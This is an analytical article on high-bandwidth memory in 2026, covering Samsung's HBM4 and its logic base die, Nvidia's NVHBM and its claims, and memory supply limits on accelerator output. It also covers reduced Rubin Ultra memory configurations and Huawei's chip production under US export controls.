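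Accounts of Samsung's progress conflict. 박 reports that the company began commercial HBM4 shipments in February and said in its first-quarter results that it was selling HBM4 in volume for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. But in mid-July Wang (2026), in *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*, cited industry sources who said that Nvidia had so far paid only for evaluation samples. Samsung's later results make it unlikely that Nvidia withheld volume orders for long. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter and reached 60% of its HBM sales. These figures include sales to other customers, so they don't show when Nvidia placed its order.

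Samsung may also be early with the next generation. Its 12-layer HBM4E passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September, according to a Korean newspaper cited in HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). Samsung had not confirmed this when the article appeared. It plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027.

### The base die becomes a logic chip

Samsung's recovery in HBM4 owes much to two choices of manufacturing process. As 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, it made the memory dies on 1c, the sixth generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM, while its rivals began HBM4 with the 1b process they already used for HBM3E. Samsung also made the base die on its own 4-nanometre logic process.

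Earlier generations used a DRAM process for the base die as well as for the memory. DRAM processes suit dense arrays of capacitors, but a base die mostly moves and checks signals. A logic process, the kind used for processors, offers smaller transistors and more layers of wiring. *ISSCC 2026*, a SemiAnalysis review of a chip conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), reports that with a logic base die, Samsung cut the supply voltage for the data lines from 1.1 V to 0.75 V. The energy needed to switch a line rises with the square of the voltage, so each full swing should take a little under half as much energy as before.

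The new base die also made testing more realistic. In HBM3E, the test circuits could run only a small set of fixed patterns. Samsung's HBM4 base die can issue any command a real processor would, at full speed, so engineers can find weak stacks before putting them into an expensive package.

Stacked dies also respond at slightly different times, which limits how fast the processor can read from them. When Samsung's HBM4 powers up, it measures and corrects the delay on each of its 32 channels. This correction alone raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 Gb/s. The smaller 1c memory cells left space for more TSVs, which widened the timing margin further. The stack reached 11 Gb/s with a core voltage below 1 V and 13 Gb/s at higher voltages.

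| Maker | HBM4 base die | Memory dies in early HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm-class logic (N12) | 1b |
| Samsung | Samsung Foundry, 4 nm-class logic (SF4) | 1c |
| Micron | Made in-house | 1b |

Samsung's approach costs the most. Ahmad and colleagues say its 4-nanometre base die is more expensive than either rival's, even if Samsung's foundry gives its memory division a discount. Only about half of its 1c memory dies worked in 2025, though the yield has gradually improved. In October 2026 Samsung said that yields on the base die were among the best its foundry had ever achieved. The 1c yield matters more to the cost, however, because a stack has twelve memory dies and only one base die.

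SemiAnalysis has changed its assessment accordingly, and by April 2026 Ahmad and colleagues considered Samsung's HBM4 competitive and thought it could challenge SK hynix's dominance. The 2025 report had treated Samsung's preference for aggressive technology as a warning sign. That warning was fair for hybrid bonding, but in HBM4 the same preference led to the fastest memory anyone had demonstrated.

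Ahmad and colleagues say SK hynix still leads in reliability and stability, which are valuable advantages. Patel and colleagues say that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres. A Micron speaker quoted in Fireside Alpha's *Hot Chips '26* (2026) estimated that memory makes up 90% of the silicon in a typical GPU package, and warned that one unreliable DRAM die can make the whole package unreliable.

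### Custom base dies and the shoreline

Once the base die is a logic chip, a chip designer can customize it to take over some of the processor's work as well as pass signals along. SemiAnalysis calls this change revolutionary, but its argument is behind the paywall.

The appeal comes from the shortage of shoreline, the die edge available for connections. Doubling a processor die's width and height quadruples the room for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. Die size is also limited, because a lithography machine can print at most about 26 by 33 mm in one exposure. Standard HBM4 takes up much of the available edge because each of its 2,048 data lines needs its own circuits on the processor. The memory controller, which orders reads and writes and schedules refreshes, sits behind those circuits.

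When the memory controller moves into the base die, the processor can send simple requests for data, and the controller turns them into detailed DRAM commands inside the stack. The link between the processor and the stack no longer has to follow JEDEC's wide, relatively slow format, so designers can replace it with fewer, faster lines.

Nvidia announced a design of this kind, NVHBM, on 26 August 2026. The company claims that, compared with standard HBM4E, NVHBM provides up to 30% more bandwidth, cuts HBM power by 15% and leaves up to 25% more area on the processor for computing. In a technical account, Nvidia's engineers say the interface and its supporting circuits shrink by up to 67%. They give the gain in computing area as 25% in one part of the account and 30% in another.

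Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) finds that only the 67% figure can be checked by outsiders, because it follows from the number of pins. Nvidia has not disclosed the baseline for the other figures, and HBM4E was still at the sample stage. The chip designer Marvell had already specified the same arrangement in more detail in December 2024.

Nvidia says the power saving would let a one-gigawatt data centre with 2,000-watt accelerators fit up to 15,000 more of them. Such a site would hold about 500,000 accelerators, so the gain is at most 3%. Nvidia doesn't say whether its figure for HBM power includes the controller. The controller now produces its heat underneath the memory, which tolerates heat poorly.

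The effect on shoreline is harder to judge because Nvidia gives its savings as area, not millimetres of edge. A narrower link would leave more of the edge for connections to other chips, but it wouldn't automatically make room for more memory, since each stack is as wide as before.

### Who controls the base die

Custom dies cost more than standard ones because someone has to design the base die, test it with each maker's memory and pay for a more advanced process. A company that buys few stacks has to spread those costs over few chips. Custom dies also make the memory makers more dependent on foundries. SK hynix already relies on TSMC, and Micron may need outside help if customers want more than its in-house process can offer. If custom designs move to the newest processes, they will compete for wafers with the processors they are used with. Samsung has its own foundry, so it had an obvious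 interest in arguing for custom HBM at the Hot Chips conference in August.

Buyers also risk losing the freedom to switch suppliers. JEDEC's standard lets an accelerator designer use stacks from any maker that passes its tests, which helps when one maker has problems, as SK hynix did in 2026. A base die built around one maker's memory would remove that protection. To address this, Nvidia will have several memory makers produce a single NVHBM design, so customers should not have to qualify a separate version for each supplier.

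That would keep the memory makers interchangeable, but it would tie buyers to Nvidia. NVHBM is available only with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's system for connecting other companies' chips to its own racks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*. Many of those companies design chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, sees the product as Nvidia's attempt to extend its hold from GPUs to the memory of custom chips.

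The first named partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit. Counterpoint says the work will begin with Amazon's Trainium4, while TechRadar says Amazon has not specified a chip. In its announcement, Nvidia links Trainium4 to NVLink Fusion but doesn't explicitly promise NVHBM for the chip. Days later, the chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and agreed to offer it to its own customers, in a deal Nvidia backed with $3.5 billion.

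How much the memory makers gain from the new layer depends largely on who designs it. Kim Jung-ho, whose views Fireside Alpha summarises, argues that custom HBM will free them from the memory business's usual booms and busts by making them designers of whole systems. Under NVHBM, however, Nvidia designs the controller, the interface and the link, and the memory makers build them to order.

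## How far memory supply limits accelerator output

An accelerator needs processor dies, stacks of HBM and a package to join them, so whichever is scarcest limits how many a chipmaker can finish. Memory supply is hard to expand quickly, but a chipmaker can make more accelerators from the same supply by putting less memory on each chip. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly considered doing so with Rubin Ultra, and Huawei appears to have built half its AI chips with no HBM.

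### Why HBM supply grows slowly

A memory maker can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, but it needs extra machines. Patel and colleagues describe etchers that cut the through-silicon vias (TSVs), deposition and plating tools that fill them, and grinders that thin the wafer on a temporary carrier until the TSVs show. HBM wafers also need solder bumps on both sides. The machines that form the TSVs are the main bottleneck in converting a line, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity.

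A converted line also produces far fewer bits. SK hynix's HBM3 stores a little over half as many bits per unit area as its DDR4. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and further with HBM4E. Lower density explains a factor of 1.85, and most of the rest presumably comes from dies and stacks that fail.

Making more HBM therefore shrinks the total supply of memory. Suppose a company moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. It loses 10% of its ordinary DRAM bits and gets back about a third of those bits as HBM, so its total output falls by nearly 7%.

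New factories would help, but they take years to build, and Chiam and colleagues say the memory makers are short of cleanroom space. The Korean outlet inews24 reports that SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is growth of about 15% a year. TrendForce expects shipments of HBM bits to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand, according to Wallstreetcn's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. Some of that growth will probably have to come from wafers now used for ordinary DRAM.

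Until recently, higher margins on HBM gave the makers a good reason to give up those wafers. Patel and colleagues point out that Samsung's poor yields even helped hold prices up, since every wasted wafer tightened the overall DRAM supply. By March 2026 the incentive had reversed. Ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that Chiam and colleagues put its margins close to or above those on contracted HBM. Buyers who wanted extra HBM would have to pay enough to make up the difference, and TrendForce says the industry expects steep HBM price rises in 2027.

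HBM was already the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. In 2026, Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026) attributes the increase largely to memory.

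### Memory, packaging or processors?

Epoch AI has also estimated what share of the world's supply of each component the same four companies used in 2025. It worked out chip sales from company accounts, multiplied them by the amount of each component in each chip, and compared the totals with estimates of world output.

| Component | Share used by the four companies in 2025 |
|---|---|
| HBM, by value | over 90% |
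| CoWoS packaging | over 90% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | about 12% |

Epoch concludes that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks. The shares alone don't prove this, because few other products use HBM and AI chipmakers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. The logic figure is more informative because it shows how much capacity AI companies could still take from makers of phones and PCs.

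In 2026 all the main accelerator families were moving to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's 12%, because they include networking chips and server CPUs and cover only one process. Chiam and colleagues called N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, followed by memory. They thought the packaging constraint was easing, since chipmakers can send that work to other companies.

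SemiAnalysis also calculates that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. At 288 GB each, these would need some 200 million GB of HBM, or around 5% of 2026 demand by SemiAnalysis's figures.

A slump in consumer electronics could free some memory too. If shipments fell by 25%, the DRAM saved would equal nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. But those wafers would make only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM, enough for 20–27% of demand, and memory makers would first have to install the TSV tools. So memory supply could probably keep up with a modest increase in processors, at a higher price, but not with a large one.

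### Rubin Ultra's shrinking memory

Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to carry 1,024 GB of HBM4E. Nvidia was still presenting it that way at its GTC conference in 2026, according to heise's *Kyber Rack*. By August the news site The Information was reporting tests of versions with as little as 192 GB. The two figures break down as follows:

16 stacks × 16 layers × 4 GB = 1,024 GB

8 stacks × 8 layers × 3 GB = 192 GB

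TrendForce describes Nvidia's original design as 12-high, which doesn't fit the first line because sixteen 12-high stacks of 4 GB dies would hold only 768 GB.

Part of the drop occurs because Nvidia reportedly halved the processor as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cites SemiAnalysis as reporting that Nvidia went from four processor dies to two, and from 16 stacks to eight, because the larger package was too hard to manufacture. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* describes a board with two of the smaller packages, which would keep the total memory the same. So the cut from 16 stacks to eight had little to do with the memory shortage. Memory per processor die would fall from 256 GB to 96 GB, a factor of 2.7 instead of 5.3. That would still be less than the ordinary Rubin's 144 GB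 per die.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) lists the four kinds of memory that Nvidia was considering. With eight stacks, and the die sizes and speeds expected for each generation, they would give roughly these results:

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 29–33 TB/s | 12–13 ms |
| 8-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 29–33 TB/s | 8–9 ms |
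| 12-high HBM4 | 288 GB | 23–25 TB/s | 12–13 ms |
| 8-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 23–25 TB/s | 8–9 ms |

Shorter stacks let Nvidia build more GPUs from the same memory. A GPU with eight 12-high stacks uses 96 DRAM dies, while one with eight 8-high stacks uses 64, so the same supply of dies is enough for 1.5 times as many GPUs. Shorter stacks also fail less often because they have fewer bonds. If 99% of bonds succeed, the ratio rises to about 1.56.

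Each of those GPUs has the same bandwidth as before, so total bandwidth rises by 50% while total capacity barely changes. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster data lines and its second is shipping more GPUs, so layers are the obvious thing to cut. But Nvidia would also need 50% more processors, and N3 wafers are scarce.

Nvidia has not confirmed any of this. It told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact, but it was responding to a report that Rubin Ultra's rack had slipped to 2028. The same article, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, covers the tests of 192 GB and 256 GB versions, the capacities that eight of the 8-high stacks Wang reported in September would give. According to inews24, Nvidia had tried at least three samples and had not settled the specification or the price. TrendForce's *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux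 as Supply Tightens* (2026) expects the choice to depend on how HBM4E performs in verification in the second half of 2026.

According to TrendForce, Nvidia halved the ordinary DRAM on its Vera Rubin modules because it expected the shortage to last into 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) also reports that the HBM in the eight-GPU Rubin system fell by 300 GB, or about 13%, though the shortage may not have been the reason.

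### Do models grow to fill any memory?

Rubin Ultra fits poorly with the claim that developers fill whatever memory they get. In March Chiam and colleagues still expected it to have nearly four times Rubin's memory, and they named rising memory per chip as the main driver of HBM demand. But Rubin had no more memory than the GB300 before it, as SemiAnalysis notes, and Rubin Ultra may have less. If an extra gigabyte were always worth buying, Nvidia would have little reason to test versions with less memory. At 2026 prices, its customers may prefer more GPUs with less memory each.

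That doesn't show that models have stopped growing. Developers split large models across many GPUs, so the memory of a whole rack matters more than that of one chip. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that smaller memories could make developers reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs. A model whose weights and caches took 10 TB would fit on ten of the 1,024 GB packages, with 40 processor dies in total, but would need 53 of the 192 GB packages, with 106 dies.

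Patel and colleagues also describe what developers do when memory runs short. They store weights at lower precision, for example, or recompute intermediate results instead of keeping them, and they drop these techniques when more HBM arrives. This makes the claim hard to test, because it fits both cases where memory is full and cases where developers manage with less. A fair test would need the sizes of leading models over time, which most developers don't publish. The 2026 shortage fits the claim, but a surge in users could also explain it, even if models stayed the same size.

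Offloading the KV cache is one way to manage with less HBM. The GPU builds the cache during prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt. Patel and colleagues say that prefill usually produces the cache more slowly than the system can move it to ordinary DRAM or a solid-state drive, so most of it need not stay in HBM for long. The GPU can also pass the cache to another GPU that generates the reply. The system prompt, the instructions that every conversation shares, stays in HBM. Solid-state drives wear out with rewriting, so DRAM is better for AI agents that constantly fetch new documents.

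An H100 with room for four conversations of 5 GB each can serve eight users in turn if each spends half the time reading replies and the operator moves idle caches out of the GPU's memory. This offloading frees space but doesn't add bandwidth. The GPU still works on only four conversations at once, so it generates no more tokens per second than it did with four busy ones.

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same wafers, so offloading moves demand from one scarce product to another. Patel and colleagues' analogy with a processor's caches fails here, because processor makers build those caches into their own chips. Nvidia had planned 1,536 GB of ordinary memory for each Vera processor, three times as much as for its predecessor. Halving that to 768 GB would leave less room for offloaded caches.

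### Huawei and Chinese HBM

China shows what happens when HBM supply nearly stops. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced export controls on HBM, with full compliance due by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the controls ban all loose HBM stacks but allow finished chips containing HBM if they stay under limits on computing power. A month later, SemiAnalysis's sequel, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), described the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The difference matters because much of China's stockpile is HBM2E.

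The August report also forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would start mass production of 8-high HBM2 in the first half of 2025, which had already ended, and match Micron's TSV capacity by the end of the year. Four weeks later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet built out the tooling to convert its lines to HBM. They now forecast that it would match Micron in 2026, and in total production capacity rather than TSV capacity.

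The August forecast was wrong. SemiAnalysis later estimated, in figures that Epoch AI uses, that CXMT was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, about 2% of its capacity. Micron, which had a fifth of world HBM revenue, surely started far more.

Patel and colleagues' most serious allegation is that banned HBM was reaching China through a network involving CoAsia Electronics, Faraday and SPIL, in packages from which buyers could unsolder the memory. By September, CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue had returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believed their trade had stopped and credited its own exposure of the scheme. Epoch estimates the volumes from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue and calls the result highly speculative. Revenue can jump for other reasons, so this is weak evidence of what the companies shipped.

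The stockpile was much larger than the amounts allegedly smuggled. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

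SemiAnalysis expected the foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory to run out by the end of 2025. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, while the Chinese foundry SMIC could have made processors for over 5 million.

Epoch's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million Huawei chips:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
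| Ascend 950PR | No HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree on Chinese HBM. Epoch's 240,000 chips have 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total, while SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks would hold 32 million GB at 16 GB each. Most of the difference arises because Epoch assumes a quarter of CXMT's output goes to other Chinese chip designers. The agreement is only weak evidence for the forecasts, because Epoch's model starts from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures.

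Patel, Kourabi and colleagues underestimated the other sources of memory. The stockpile lasted longer than they expected. They also dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use, but Huawei found a use for one. Epoch thinks Huawei's 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. The chip's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C, but Huawei built it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth than writing the reply. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which is also a prefill chip that emphasises computing power over memory bandwidth.

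Contrary to SemiAnalysis's prediction, the shortage did not reduce Huawei's output, but it changed what Huawei built. Epoch's figures show a slight drop in chips with HBM, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000.

Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow from about three times to nine over the same period. More memory would help Huawei a great deal, but its processors would increasingly limit its output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

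Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also argue that the controls work and that the United States should tighten them, starting with CXMT, which was not on the US trade blacklist in September 2025. Within a month, SemiAnalysis forecast both rapid growth at CXMT, which makes tighter controls look urgent, and falling output at Huawei, which makes the existing controls look effective. Neither forecast has held up well, although SemiAnalysis's estimate of Chinese HBM output in 2026 still looks reasonable.
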